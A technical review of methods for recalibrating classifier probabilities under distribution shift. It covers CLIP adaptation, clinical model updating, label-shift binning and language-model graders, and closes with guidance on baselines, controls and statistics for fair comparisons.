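SICL's advantage is largest when the inputs keep changing. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, source temperature scaling had an average ECE of about 14% when the type of corruption was fixed and 44% when it varied over time. PseudoCal's ECE rose from about 13% to about 20%, while SICL's stayed at 7% or less. However, the main comparison leaves out the adapted models' raw probabilities, so it doesn't show how often any of these methods made calibration worse.

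### Restoring the original uncertainty

Much of the recent work concerns CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with a text description of each possible class. CLIP can do this without training on the task, so adapted versions can be compared with the original. In *The Illusion of Progress?*, Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 adaptation methods on 15 datasets and found that methods that raised accuracy often made the model less trustworthy on measures including calibration.

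Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, measured the damage and proposed a correction, ZAEC. The table gives their averages, in per cent, over four variants of the ImageNet photograph collection.

| Adaptation method | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE, source temperature scaling | ECE, ZAEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.19 | 4.97 | — | — |
| TPT | 59.80 | 12.09 | 6.74 | 5.64 |
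| TPS | 63.23 | 28.47 | 14.14 | 8.19 |
| TDA | 58.51 | 10.93 | 7.05 | 5.59 |
| DPE | 63.87 | 22.37 | 10.80 | 6.68 |
| DLAE | 64.09 | 21.47 | 10.26 | 6.67 |

Adaptation worsens calibration even on images whose predicted class it leaves unchanged. On one of the four variants, 61 to 90% of images kept their predicted class, depending on the method. Accuracy on those images therefore stayed the same, but their average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and their ECE by 9 to 20 points.

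ZAEC compares the entropy of each prediction before and after adaptation. If adaptation lowered it, ZAEC raises the temperature for that image until the entropy returns to its original value; otherwise it leaves the prediction alone. With two classes, a prediction that went from 0.7 to 0.9 would return to 0.7. If adaptation had also switched the class, ZAEC would keep the new class and give it the original confidence of 0.7. ZAEC therefore doesn't change accuracy, and it needs no labels. On five ImageNet datasets, it also lowered the average log loss of TPT from 1.67 to 1.60.

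ZAEC's correction depends on the original model being well calibrated. On Caltech101, a set of object photographs, unadapted CLIP was underconfident and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.07%. DPE raised its confidence and reduced the ECE to 1.69%, but ZAEC then reversed most of that increase in confidence, which raised the ECE to 5.38%.

*Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) generalises borrowing calibration from a reference model, and has the same weakness. Its method improves a model's probabilities without labels if the reference is approximately calibrated, which users must know from experience with the reference or the domain. For users who lack this knowledge, the paper suggests choosing the reference with a small labelled set.

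## Recalibrating with a few labelled target examples

With a small random sample of labelled target cases, the main decision is how many parameters to fit, because a few labels can support only a few reliable estimates.

### One parameter, two or a flexible curve

In this table, z is the model's logit and σ is the sigmoid function.

| Calibrator | New probability | Parameters | What it can correct |
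|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | σ(z + b) | 1 | Probabilities that are all too low or all too high |
| Temperature only | σ(z/T) | 1 | Probabilities that are too extreme or too close to 0.5 |
| Slope and intercept (Platt scaling) | σ(az + b) | 2 | Both of these errors |
| Flexible curve, such as isotonic regression | Any non-decreasing function of z | Grows with the data | Errors that vary irregularly with the score |

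A rate estimated from 16 labels has a standard error of up to 0.125. If a calibrator divides those labels equally among four score ranges, it estimates each rate from only four labels, and the standard error can reach 0.25.

In large samples, each fitted parameter adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss, where n is the number of labels. An extra parameter is worth fitting if it otherwise reduces the loss by more than that. In the two-score example, where the share of positives rises from 50% to 80%, the log loss of the raw scores is 0.126 higher than that of the true rates. The table splits this excess into the part that would remain with any number of labels and the part due to having only 16.

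| Calibrator | Excess with unlimited labels | Added by using 16 labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126 | 0 |
| Temperature only | 0.126 | 0.031 |
| Intercept only | 0 | 0.031 |
| Slope and intercept | 0 | 0.063 |

By this rule, fitting an intercept improves on the raw probabilities after about four labels, and fitting both an intercept and a slope does so after about eight. Better raw probabilities take more labels to improve. If their excess were only 0.01, the thresholds would be 50 and 100 labels.

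The approximation is too optimistic for very small samples. Only 4% of target cases in the example are negatives with a score of 0.8, so 52% of random samples of 16 contain none. When a sample contains none, Platt scaling changes a score of 0.8 to a probability of 1, which gives an infinite log loss the first time a case with that score turns out negative. The intercept-only calibrator assigns a probability of 1 only if all 16 labels are positive, which happens in 3% of samples.

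A single fitted parameter must also match the type of miscalibration. Fitting only a temperature cannot correct for changed class frequencies, and an intercept alone does not help when a model is equally overconfident in both directions.

### Updating clinical models

Medical researchers call these options *model updating* and have long compared them. *Intercept updating* adds the constant that makes the average prediction equal the event rate in the new sample. *Logistic recalibration* also fits a slope, as Platt scaling does. *Model revision* re-estimates the weight of every input, so it needs the inputs as well as the scores.

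Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, start from a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent (unlikely to cause harm). The model was developed on 409 clinical patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men whose cancer was found by screening, 49% did. The slope was almost perfect at 1.01, but the intercept was too low by 2.58. Adding 2.58 to the log-odds changes a predicted 20% to 77%.

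Prior correction with the two observed class frequencies would have added only 1.37, about half of what was needed. In another of their examples, it would have made the predictions worse. A model of death after brain injury was moved from a population where 24% died to one of 822 patients where 34% died, but its intercept was off by only −0.01. The inputs already accounted for the higher death rate, as they should under covariate shift, so prior correction would have wrongly added about 0.5 to every logit. Intercept updating avoids both mistakes because it compares the labels with the predictions for the same patients.

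To choose how much to update, Vergouwe and colleagues run up to three likelihood-ratio tests:

1. Compare full revision with the original model. If revision does not fit significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare revision with intercept updating. If it does not fit significantly better, update only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare revision with logistic recalibration, and revise the model only if the difference is significant.

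For the prostate model, revision fitted far better than the original model (a chi-square of 326 with 8 degrees of freedom) but not significantly better than a new intercept (7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, p = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. Revision would have made predictions too extreme for future patients, with an estimated calibration slope of 0.86, or 0.76 if fitted to only the first 100 men. For the brain-injury model, the procedure selected revision when it used all 822 patients, but mostly the original model or logistic recalibration in small samples. Someone who has only a model's scores could use the same approach to compare Platt scaling with the raw probabilities and then with a new intercept.

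The number of events matters as well as the number of patients. Steyerberg, Borsboom and colleagues (2004), in *Validation and updating of predictive logistic regression models*, updated a model of death after a heart attack on samples ranging from 200 patients with 14 deaths to 10,000 patients with 700 deaths. With 14 deaths, a new intercept has a standard error of about 0.28 on the logit scale, roughly the same as with 50 patients of whom 25 died. Steyerberg and colleagues preferred updates with few parameters, and recommended fuller revision only when the sample was relatively large and shrinkage was used to pull the new coefficients back towards their recalibrated values.

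Estimating a slope well takes more labels than estimating an overall level. In an example in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, measuring the ratio of observed to expected events with the chosen precision takes 423 patients, and measuring the calibration slope with its chosen precision takes 949.

But fixing the slope at 1 causes a lasting error if the true slope has changed. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026) simulated a change in the patient mix, the event rate and the effect of one predictor at once. The target sample was just large enough to develop a model from scratch by published guidelines. The table shows the calibration slope on new target patients over 200 repetitions.

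| Method | Median slope | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New model from target data only | 0.73 | 0.54–0.95 |
| Related model with a new intercept | 0.75 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Related model with logistic recalibration | 1.00 | 0.74–1.29 |

Intercept updating gave results that varied little between runs but were consistently wrong. Logistic recalibration was right on average, though a single run could be far off in either direction. Another reason to fit a slope, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, is that a model developed on a small sample is probably overfitted, so a new intercept alone will typically not be enough.

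Local recalibration can also make a good model worse. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) reports simulations in which every patient's true risk was known. One model was TabPFN-3.5, a pretrained network that predicts from a table of past patients without any fitting. With 500 past patients and an event rate of 10%, its predictions were off by 1.5 percentage points on average. Logistic recalibration on 100 local patients raised this error to 3.5 points. Sampling error is enough to explain the increase, because a 10% rate measured on 100 patients has a standard error of 3 points, twice the model's original error.

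With 500 local patients, intercept updating and logistic recalibration left these models about as good as before or slightly better. They helped a lot only when the original model was poor, such as a logistic regression developed on 200 patients with a 3% event rate, whose error they more than halved. Isotonic regression performed worst with either 100 or 500 patients. The simulated local patients seem to have come from the same population as the development data, which left little to correct. When Ebrahim moved models between real populations with different event rates, recalibration on 500 local patients corrected most of the resulting error.

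Many hospitals have too few patients to meet sample-size guidelines. Brown, Malin and Davis (2026), in *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, studied a readmission model at one city hospital and two small satellite hospitals in Tennessee. Under the guidelines, the small hospitals needed 16,461 and 15,299 patients, but they had 3,187 and 905. Local Platt scaling still brought calibration closer to the ideal there, although the results became more variable. Recalibration can therefore help even when a hospital has fewer patients than the guidelines recommend.

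Pooling the data from all three hospitals helped little, because the city hospital supplied 88 to 97% of the cases and the pooled calibrator was almost the same as the city hospital's own. Brown and colleagues also repeated local patients at random until the sample reached the recommended size, although this adds no new information about the population. The repetition worked at the larger satellite hospital but not at the smaller one, where they suspect overfitting.

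### Keeping the source calibrator and correcting its class frequencies

The labelled source data can supply the shape of the calibrator, so that the target labels only have to adjust it. Sun, Song and Hero (2023), in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, do this in two stages for a target domain that differs by label shift:

1. Calibrate on source data with bins of equal size, using the share of positives in each bin, much as in Podkopaev and Ramdas's label-shifted binning.
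2. Count the classes in the target labels, estimate the weight of each class as ŵ(y) = Q̂(y)/P̂(y), and apply prior correction to the bins' shares.

The method can therefore work without the source data, if the model's developers supply the source calibrator and the source class frequencies.

Sun and colleagues measure the average squared difference between the recalibrated probability and the true rate at each score. This error has two parts, the remaining calibration error and the refinement lost by giving every case in a bin the same probability. With B bins and n labels, the first part scales as B/n, and the second scales as 1/B² if the true rate varies smoothly enough. The number of bins that minimises the total error grows as n^(1/3), and the error then falls as n^(−2/3).

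Recalibrating from scratch to an error of ε takes a number of target labels that grows as ε^(−3/2). With enough source data, the two-stage method needs a number that grows only as 1/ε, because it uses the target labels to estimate a single class frequency. Reducing the error tenfold therefore takes about 32 times as many target labels from scratch, but 10 times as many with the two-stage method. These growth rates are derived from upper bounds and don't give the number of labels needed for a particular problem.

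In one simulation, half of the 1,000 source cases were positive, compared with about 10% of the 100 target cases, and the original classifier was badly underconfident.

| Method | Calibration error | Lost refinement | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning on source labels | 0.016 | 0.0032 | 0.019 |
| Binning on target labels | 0.0020 | 0.049 | 0.051 |
| Prior correction of raw scores | 0.026 | 0 | 0.026 |
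| Two-stage method | 0.0002 | 0.0032 | 0.0034 |

Binning on target labels was well calibrated but had the largest total error. With 100 labels, the rule gives about four bins of 25 cases. Nearly all the positives fall in the top bin with about 15 negatives, so every case in that bin gets a probability of about 0.4, even though the original scores separate the two classes well.

This comparison somewhat favours the two-stage method, because the alternative fits a separate rate for each bin. The error of Platt scaling also shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the true relation has the form it assumes, as it does in this simulation. Sun and colleagues point out that under label shift, the error can shrink just as fast with unlabelled target cases, because EM and similar methods can estimate the class frequencies from them. Labels do make the estimate more precise, and in the two-score example,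 100 labelled cases give the share of positives as precisely as about 380 unlabelled ones.

The method uses the target labels only to count classes, so it would have produced the same error as prior correction on the brain-injury model. Intercept updating could replace the second stage with little loss of precision. With 100 labels in the two-score example, the constant added to the logits has a standard error of 0.25 from class counts and 0.29 from intercept updating. Intercept updating would need about 36% more labels to be as precise as the class counts, a modest increase for a method that doesn't assume label shift.

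### Language-model graders with 16 target labels

In Afrin and Shihab's experiment, a grader is a language model that reads a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, then writes a number from 0 to 1 for how likely that answer is to be correct. The questions come from eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, two sets of yes-or-no questions, summarisation, programming and common misconceptions.

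Each domain has 40 items, split into sets of 24 and 16. When a domain is the source, its 24 items supply the labels for the calibrator. When it is the target, its 16 items supply the target labels and the other 24 are the test set. With 13 graders and two models writing answers, there are 1,176 transfers from one domain to another. The main results cover 448 of these, from eight open models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters, all grading the same answers. The raw probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414.

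| Calibrator | Labels | Change in Brier score (95% interval) | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source temperature scaling | 24 source | −0.147 (−0.231 to −0.081) | 0.13 |
| Source Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.149 to 0.005) | 0.34 |
| Source isotonic regression | 24 source | −0.078 (−0.198 to −0.009) | 0.33 |
| Weighted Platt scaling | 24 source | −0.052 (−0.153 to 0.007) | 0.34 |
| EM after source Platt scaling | 24 source | +0.023 (−0.050 to 0.088) | 0.49 |
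| Temperature scaling on the seven other domains | 168 source | −0.163 (−0.245 to −0.090) | 0.17 |
| Target temperature scaling | 16 target | −0.171 (−0.254 to −0.097) | 0.09 |
| Target Platt scaling | 16 target | −0.136 (−0.227 to −0.056) | 0.12 |

Temperature scaling did better than Platt scaling, whether fitted on source or target labels. With source labels, this is probably because Platt scaling's intercept carries over the source domain's share of correct answers, which may be very different in the target domain. With target labels, the intercept is fitted to the right domain, but 16 labels are few for two parameters. The gap was larger in log loss, which fell by 3.90 with target temperature scaling and 2.32 with target Platt scaling. The experiment did not test an intercept-only calibrator, so it cannot show whether temperature was the best single parameter.

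These improvements are less impressive than they look. Giving every answer a probability of 0.5 always produces a Brier score of 0.25, an improvement of 0.164 that requires no labels or grader. Target temperature scaling did only slightly better than this, at 0.243, and source temperature scaling did worse, at 0.267.

The target calibrators also have only 64 distinct results among the 448. A calibrator fitted on target labels does not depend on the source domain, so each combination of grader and target domain is counted seven times. The harm rate of 0.09 corresponds to six of the 64 combinations, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.24. Each combination has only 24 test items, so some of those six could be due to chance.

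The ranking was fairly stable, however. Over ten random splits of the items, target temperature scaling improved the Brier score by 0.152 to 0.186 and was always best or tied for best. With answers from a different model, it improved the score by 0.155 with a harm rate of 0.05, while EM worsened the score by 0.043 with a harm rate of 0.59.

Platt scaling fitted on the seven other domains caused the rise in decision loss mentioned earlier, from 0.507 to 0.728. If a wrong answer had a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 0.5, the average loss with 37% of answers accepted could not exceed 0.685. The calculation must therefore have penalised errors more heavily, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

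### Stronger graders

Afrin and Shihab repeated the experiment with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model released in 2025. The table shows average Brier scores.

| Graders | Raw | Source Platt scaling | Target Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, 1.1 to 7 billion parameters | 0.414 | 0.362 | 0.278 |
| Four models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 0.299 | 0.317 | 0.181 |
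| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.232 | 0.284 | 0.180 |

Source Platt scaling helped the weakest graders and harmed the stronger ones. For the four mid-sized models, its harm rate was 0.55. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5's probabilities worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Stronger graders start with better probabilities, so there is less error to remove, and an intercept fitted on another domain can do more harm.

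These results also support using target labels more strongly than the main results do, because target Platt scaling brought the stronger graders well below 0.25. Their scores must have contained useful information that recalibration preserved. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, target Platt scaling did no harm in any of the eight domains, but one grader is not enough to establish a trend.

### Why weighting changed nothing

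Weighted Platt scaling gave almost identical results to ordinary Platt scaling. To check whether a bug in their code was the reason, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the graders' real scores, with 200 source cases and 2,000 target cases in each run. In one of these shifts, the true rate was 0.75 for scores below the median and 0.25 for scores above it. High scores were more common in the source domain, and low scores were more common in the target domain. Platt scaling with a non-negative slope cannot represent a rate that falls as the score rises, so the best fit depended heavily on which scores were common.

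| Artificial shift | Unweighted Platt scaling | Estimated correction | Correction with true weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift, unsuitable calibrator | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Mild covariate shift | 0.232 | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

The figures are Brier scores on the target domain, and the label-shift row uses EM and the true class ratio instead of input weights. In the first row, weighting removed nearly all the error that it could, but reaching the ideal score of 0.1875 would require a calibrator with the right shape. In the second row, weighting made no difference because the calibrator already fitted both domains well. In the last row, the relation between score and outcome was reversed, which no weighting of source cases can reveal.

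On the real transfers, the weights came from the words and word pairs in the questions, which barely overlapped between domains. The clipped weights were therefore almost equal, and fitting with equal weights is ordinary Platt scaling. Other features might have given more overlap.

Afrin and Shihab conclude from EM's failure that the real shifts were not label shift either. That is plausible for domains as different as programming and summarisation. But EM could have failed even under pure label shift, because it had only 16 unlabelled target cases and often started from a poor source calibrator.

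### A test for rejecting a calibrator

Instead of fitting a new calibrator, one could use the target labels to decide whether to reject an existing one. Afrin and Shihab's test starts with their lower bound on the calibration error, which is the accuracy gap between the two domains minus the change in average score. It then subtracts any gap between average score and accuracy in the source domain, and an allowance for sampling error. If the result exceeds a chosen tolerance, the calibration error is too high, with 95% confidence. A result below the tolerance doesn't show that the calibrator is good.

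The allowance makes the test very weak. With n labels from each domain and six candidate calibrators, it is

6 · √(log(560)/(2n)).

For n = 16 this margin is 2.7, but an accuracy gap cannot exceed 1, so the test can never reject a calibrator. For n = 1,024 the margin is 0.33, so with a tolerance of 0.10 the test rejects only if the remaining gap exceeds 0.43. In simulations based on the graders' scores, the test detected none of the calibrators whose true error exceeded 0.10 with up to 256 target labels, and only 13% with 1,024.

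The Brier score of the raw probabilities on the same 16 labelled items was simpler to calculate and more informative. It helped to predict the error after recalibration, and did so again when a different model wrote the answers.

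## Designing a fair comparison with the uncalibrated model

Recalibrated probabilities can beat the raw ones in a new domain even if the data from that domain contributed nothing to the improvement. Many networks are overconfident in both the source domain and the new one, so a temperature fitted on source data alone would also have helped. Identifying the cause of an improvement therefore requires other baselines besides the raw probabilities.

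### The baselines

| Baseline | Data it uses | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probabilities | None | Whether recalibration was worth doing |
| Source-only calibration | Labelled source cases | How much of the gain required target data |
| Simple calibrator with the same target labels | The labels that the new method used | Whether the method makes good use of its labels |
| Oracle calibrator | Plentiful target labels | How much improvement was possible |

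Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, show why the second row matters. They corrected models of tabular data using labelled source cases, weighted so that their inputs resembled the target's. As a control, they made the same correction with equal weights. They measured predictive performance, but the same reasoning applies to calibration. On the covariate shifts that had harmed the model most, the weighted correction improved performance by 24.5% on average, and the control, which used no target data, improved it by 24.2%. Almost all of the gain therefore came from the extra source data. With a linear model too simple for the data, however, the equal-weight correction gained little or nothing on harmful shifts, while weighting helped substantially.

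Source-only calibration can also fail to reduce calibration error on the new domain. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a temperature fitted on clean satellite images left one model's ECE on cloudy images at 0.403, compared with 0.400 for the raw probabilities. If another method improved on the raw probabilities there, ordinary source calibration could not explain the improvement.

A version of the third baseline can be built for any kind of extra data. An energy-based calibrator had performed best in earlier tests on artificially corrupted images, but its developers had fitted it partly on photographs of textures unrelated to the task. Roschewitz and colleagues also fitted temperature scaling and other standard calibrators partly on these photographs, labelling each one as equally likely to belong to every class. With this change, they found no significant differences between the calibrators on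 shifted data.

An oracle calibrator shows only the best result that its own type of correction can achieve. In the label-shift example, the oracle temperature leaves the raw scores unchanged, so prior correction easily beats it. Hu and colleagues fitted their oracle on the same target labels that they used for scoring, which makes its result look slightly better than it should. This effect is small when one temperature is fitted to thousands of images, but it could be large when a flexible calibrator is fitted to 50 labels.

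### The share of the gap closed

A convenient summary is the share of the gap between source-only and oracle calibration that a method closes:

share = (S_source − S_method) / (S_source − S_oracle),

where S is a score such as the ECE or Brier score, for which lower is better. A share of 0 means that the method did no better than source-only calibration, and a negative share means that it did worse.

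The table applies this to Hu and colleagues' ECEs, in percentage points, for networks that one method had adapted to the four Office-Home domains.

| Target domain | Raw | Source temperature scaling | PseudoCal | Target labels | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 10.07 | 6.19 | 2.42 | 1.71 | 84% |
| Clip art | 22.35 | 17.54 | 2.93 | 1.91 | 93% |
| Product pictures | 8.61 | 3.98 | 5.84 | 2.29 | −110% |
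| Real-world photographs | 6.06 | 3.03 | 5.07 | 1.69 | −152% |
| Average | 11.77 | 7.68 | 4.07 | 1.90 | 62% |

PseudoCal was better calibrated than the raw probabilities in all four domains but worse than source temperature scaling in two. It would have closed 78% of the gap if the gap were measured from the raw probabilities, but that figure includes improvement that source labels alone could provide. For the same networks, the weighting methods CPCS and TransCal had average ECEs of 11.81 and 14.73, closing −71% and −122% of the gap measured from source temperature scaling.

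The share is best calculated from average scores, as in the last row. Averaging the four separate shares would give −21%, because a two-point loss becomes a large negative share when the gap is under two points. The share has no meaning if the oracle is no better than source-only calibration. This happened in Amoukou and colleagues' study for shifts that made the task easier, where the control with target labels improved performance by 13.4% and the source control by 14.0%. The gap was wide when inputs and class frequencies both changed. In the hardest group, their method improved performance by 6.2%, compared with 4.2% for the source control and 49.7% for the control with target labels. This was the largest gain of any method without target labels, but it closed only 4% of the gap.

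### Ways of producing a shift

Researchers often create shifts artificially, and the way they do it can decide which methods succeed.

| Source of the shift | What it guarantees | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the classes | Label shift | EM, prior correction, LaSCal |
| Splitting on an input feature | Covariate shift, with some overlap | Importance weighting |
| Mixing two balanced datasets | Unchanged class frequencies | Source-only calibration |
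| Corrupting images | Unchanged class frequencies, changed images | A temperature estimated from target inputs |
| A new site, device or year | Nothing | No method in particular |

The usual way to resample classes is the *artificial-prevalence protocol*. For each dataset, Moreo builds 100 test samples of 250 held-out cases, drawing each sample's share of positives at random between 0 and 1. The cases within each class are chosen at random, so label shift holds exactly.

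Drawing the share of positives uniformly also produces many severe shifts. If half of the training cases are positive, the share changes by 25 percentage points on average. In one of Moreo's datasets, where 2.1% of cases are positive, it changes by 48 points on average. That dataset also has only about 34 positives in its test portion, so a sample made up mostly of positives must include the same cases several times. A hospital that expects a change of five points would learn little from the error averaged over all shifts, and would find Moreo's plot of error against the size of the shift more useful.

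To get a pure covariate shift, Amoukou and colleagues split a dataset on one feature, for example at its median. The source domain is one part plus a random 10% of the other, and the remaining 90% is the target domain. Selecting cases by an input leaves P(y | x) unchanged, and the 10% gives the source some cases like those in the target. The data therefore meet every requirement for weighting, which is rare in practice.

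Moreo trained classifiers on reviews from one of three collections (IMDb, Rotten Tomatoes and Yelp), then drew 100 test samples in which the share of reviews from a second collection rose steadily from 0 to 100%. The paper describes this as covariate shift, but the protocol doesn't ensure that similar reviews have the same chance of being positive in both collections. All three collections are balanced, so the class frequencies stay fixed and a method that estimates new ones can only do harm. On average, half of the test reviews still come from the source collection, which helps source-only calibration.

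Image corruptions make it easy to vary the severity of a shift. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests a fixed classifier, trained on clean images, on images with one type of camera noise at five levels. This is not label shift, because the class frequencies stay the same while the images within each class change. The clean source data also contain few images like the noisy ones, which limits how much weighting methods can help. The network often becomes too confident about every class, and a single temperature can partly correct this. The energy-based calibrator's lost advantage suggests that success on such tests may not carry over to real shifts.

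Real changes of site usually combine several shifts. In Roschewitz and colleagues' study, moving from one collection of chest X-rays to another changed the scanners, the patients and the frequency of disease. Their retinal photographs came from three countries and were taken with equipment ranging from high-quality scanners to mobile phones. Tests on real shifts come closest to actual use, but they cannot show which change caused a failure. Testing on both real and artificial shifts is therefore more informative than testing on either alone.

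### Keeping labels and inputs separate

A test uses labels to fit calibrators, choose settings and score the results, and each of these needs separate cases. Test labels can leak into the results even when no calibrator uses them. Afrin and Shihab found a correlation of 0.25 between the accuracy gap and the change in Brier score when they estimated the gap on separate cases, and 0.44 when the gap and the score shared target labels.

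The test sets had only 24 items, so chance differences in their labels affected both the measured gap and the calibrator's measured performance. If the target domain is harder than the source and a test set happens to contain unusually few correct answers, the gap will look larger than it is, and a calibrator that expects the source domain's accuracy will look worse than it is. Because these two errors move together, they strengthen the correlation.

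Target labels can also leak into the comparison through the choice of settings, which is easier to miss. Roschewitz and colleagues fixed their training settings using source-domain results, since a real user would have no labels from the shifted domain. The number of texture photographs seems to be an exception, because they set it to 10% of the calibration set after comparing several amounts on both familiar and shifted data. Using one value for all eight datasets leaves little room for overfitting, but choosing the best value for each dataset would have amounted to tuning on target labels. Details of the scoring formula can leak into a calibration method as well. Moreo computed the ECE with 15 bins and made sure that no binning-based calibrator used the same number, since the match could have given that calibrator an unfair advantage.

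The result also depends on whether a method adapts to the same unlabelled inputs on which it is scored. Scoring it on those inputs is called *transductive* evaluation, and Hu and colleagues use it. It is a fair test for someone who has a fixed batch of cases to process, but it doesn't show how well the calibrator will work on later cases. The difference is greatest for small batches. In a random sample of 250 cases from a population with 50% positives, the share of positives has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points. EM run on that sample partly adjusts to its chance excess of positives or negatives, which improves its score on that sample but not on other cases. Afrin and Shihab used a harder test, running EM on 16 target items and scoring it on 24 others.

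### Positive and negative controls

A *positive control* is a shift constructed so that the method should help. If the method doesn't help, the code is probably wrong. A *negative control* is a shift on which the method cannot help, so an apparent benefit suggests a bug or data leakage.

Afrin and Shihab's artificial shifts included a positive and a negative control. The positive control combined covariate shift with an unsuitable calibrator, and the negative control reversed the relation between score and outcome. The reversal didn't change the distribution of scores, so the correct weights were all 1 and weighted Platt scaling matched ordinary Platt scaling, as expected.

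Another useful control is a test sample with no shift. The first of Moreo's mixed samples comes entirely from the source collection, so any increase in error there comes from an unnecessary correction. In simulations, one can also test the method with the true weights, as Podkopaev and Ramdas did. If the method works with the true weights but not with the estimated ones, the problem is the estimation. If it fails with both, the problem is more likely to be the assumption about the shift or the calibrator.

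### Paired differences and shared data

Some target domains are much harder than others. In Afrin and Shihab's main experiment, the raw Brier score ranged from 0.125 to 0.875 across transfers, a spread much larger than the effect of any calibrator. Scoring the raw and recalibrated probabilities on the same cases and averaging the differences removes most of this variation. In the label-shift example, prior correction lowers the Brier score by 0.042. With 100 target cases, the standard error of this difference is 0.018 for a paired comparison, and 0.031 if each set of probabilities is scored on a separate 100 cases. The unpaired comparison would need about three times as many cases per set to be as precise.

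The number of source-target pairs can greatly overstate the amount of evidence. The 448 transfers came from only eight graders and eight domains. Platt scaling fitted on the source domain had a harm rate of 0.34, with a 95% interval of 0.30 to 0.38 if the transfers are treated as independent. Afrin and Shihab instead used a *two-way cluster bootstrap*. They drew eight graders and eight domains at random with replacement, recalculated the harm rate from the corresponding transfers, and repeated this 2,000 times. This gave an interval of 0.18 to 0.48, about as wide as for 40 independent transfers.

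Repeating the random split is useful but does not replace this step. Over ten splits, the average change in Brier score from source-fitted Platt scaling ranged from −0.060 to −0.019, so the main figure of −0.052 was towards the favourable end. But all ten splits used the same graders and domains, so they could not show how results would vary with new ones.

Significance tests have the same problem. Moreo's label-shift experiments produce 4,000 test samples from ten datasets and four types of classifier, and the tests treat each sample as a separate observation. The tests correct for the number of methods compared, but samples from one dataset share cases and a classifier, so the p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. Roschewitz and colleagues used one observation per combination of dataset and network, which is more cautious, although networks tested on the same dataset still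 share images.

Evaluations should report the harm rate alongside averages, preferably for each kind of shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) includes a calibrator that did well on data like its calibration set but worse than the raw token probabilities in transfers between mathematical tasks. An average over all the paper's language, mathematics and question-answering tests could have hidden this. Even a low harm rate should be compared with a baseline's. Amoukou and colleagues' method improved performance on 97.9% of covariate shifts, but the control without target data did so on 96.9%.

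### Why a method's own estimate cannot judge it

Some methods choose their parameters by minimising an estimate of the target calibration error. The minimised value is not evidence that the method worked, partly because selecting the lowest estimate favours estimates that are too low by chance. Suppose 20 candidate calibrators are equally good, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The lowest estimate will be about 1.9 points too low on average.

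More seriously, the estimate relies on the same assumption as the correction. If only the inputs had changed in the two-score example, prior correction would raise the ECE from 0 to 0.192, but the LaSCal estimate of Popordanoska and colleagues would show the ECE falling from 0.192 to 0.

Scoring with real target labels avoids both problems, but a method can still have an advantage if the reported measure closely resembles the one it minimises. In Moreo's label-shift tests, LaSCal ranked lower on the Brier score than on ECE. Reporting a proper score that no method minimised directly helps guard against this advantage. Log loss is less neutral because ordinary temperature scaling minimises it.

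### A checklist for published results

- Find the score for source-only calibration. If it is missing, the gain over the raw probabilities may owe nothing to target data.
- Check that the simple baselines had the same target labels and any other extra data.
- Identify how the shift arose, and whether that guarantees the method's own assumption.
- Look for any setting chosen on target labels, including the number of bins or the strength of a correction.
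- See whether the method adapted to the test inputs themselves, and whether you would use it that way.
- Look for a Brier score or log loss computed from real target labels.
- Count the independent models and domains, not the pairs, and check that the intervals reflect that number.
- Find the harm rate and the largest losses, especially where the shift was small or absent.

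## What independent comparisons have found

Most of the evidence for calibrators comes from their developers, who also chose the data, error measure and baselines. Moreo ran the same tests on several of these calibrators, under both covariate shift and label shift. The comparison is independent for the established methods but not for two new ones the paper introduces.

### Covariate shift between review collections

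Moreo trained three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to classify reviews as positive or negative. The reviews came from Yelp (reviews of businesses), IMDb (film reviews by users) and Rotten Tomatoes (short film reviews by critics). Each collection was used as the source with each of the other two as the target, giving six source-target pairs and 18 combinations of pair and model. Moreo tested each combination on 100 mixed samples of 250 reviews.

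The test included CPCS and TransCal, which assume covariate shift, and LaSCal, which assumes label shift. It also included Head2Tail, a calibrator for classifiers trained on data dominated by a few classes but used where the classes are balanced. None of the four had a better average rank on calibration error than Platt scaling fitted on source labels. The table averages the Brier scores over the three models and two targets for each source.

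| Calibrator | Yelp source | IMDb source | Rotten Tomatoes source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source Platt scaling | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.171 |
| Head2Tail | 0.118 | 0.150 | 0.192 |
| TransCal | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.182 |
| CPCS | 0.131 | 0.160 | 0.195 |
| LaSCal | 0.151 | 0.150 | 0.176 |
| EM | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.481 |
| EM after bias-corrected scaling | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.228 |

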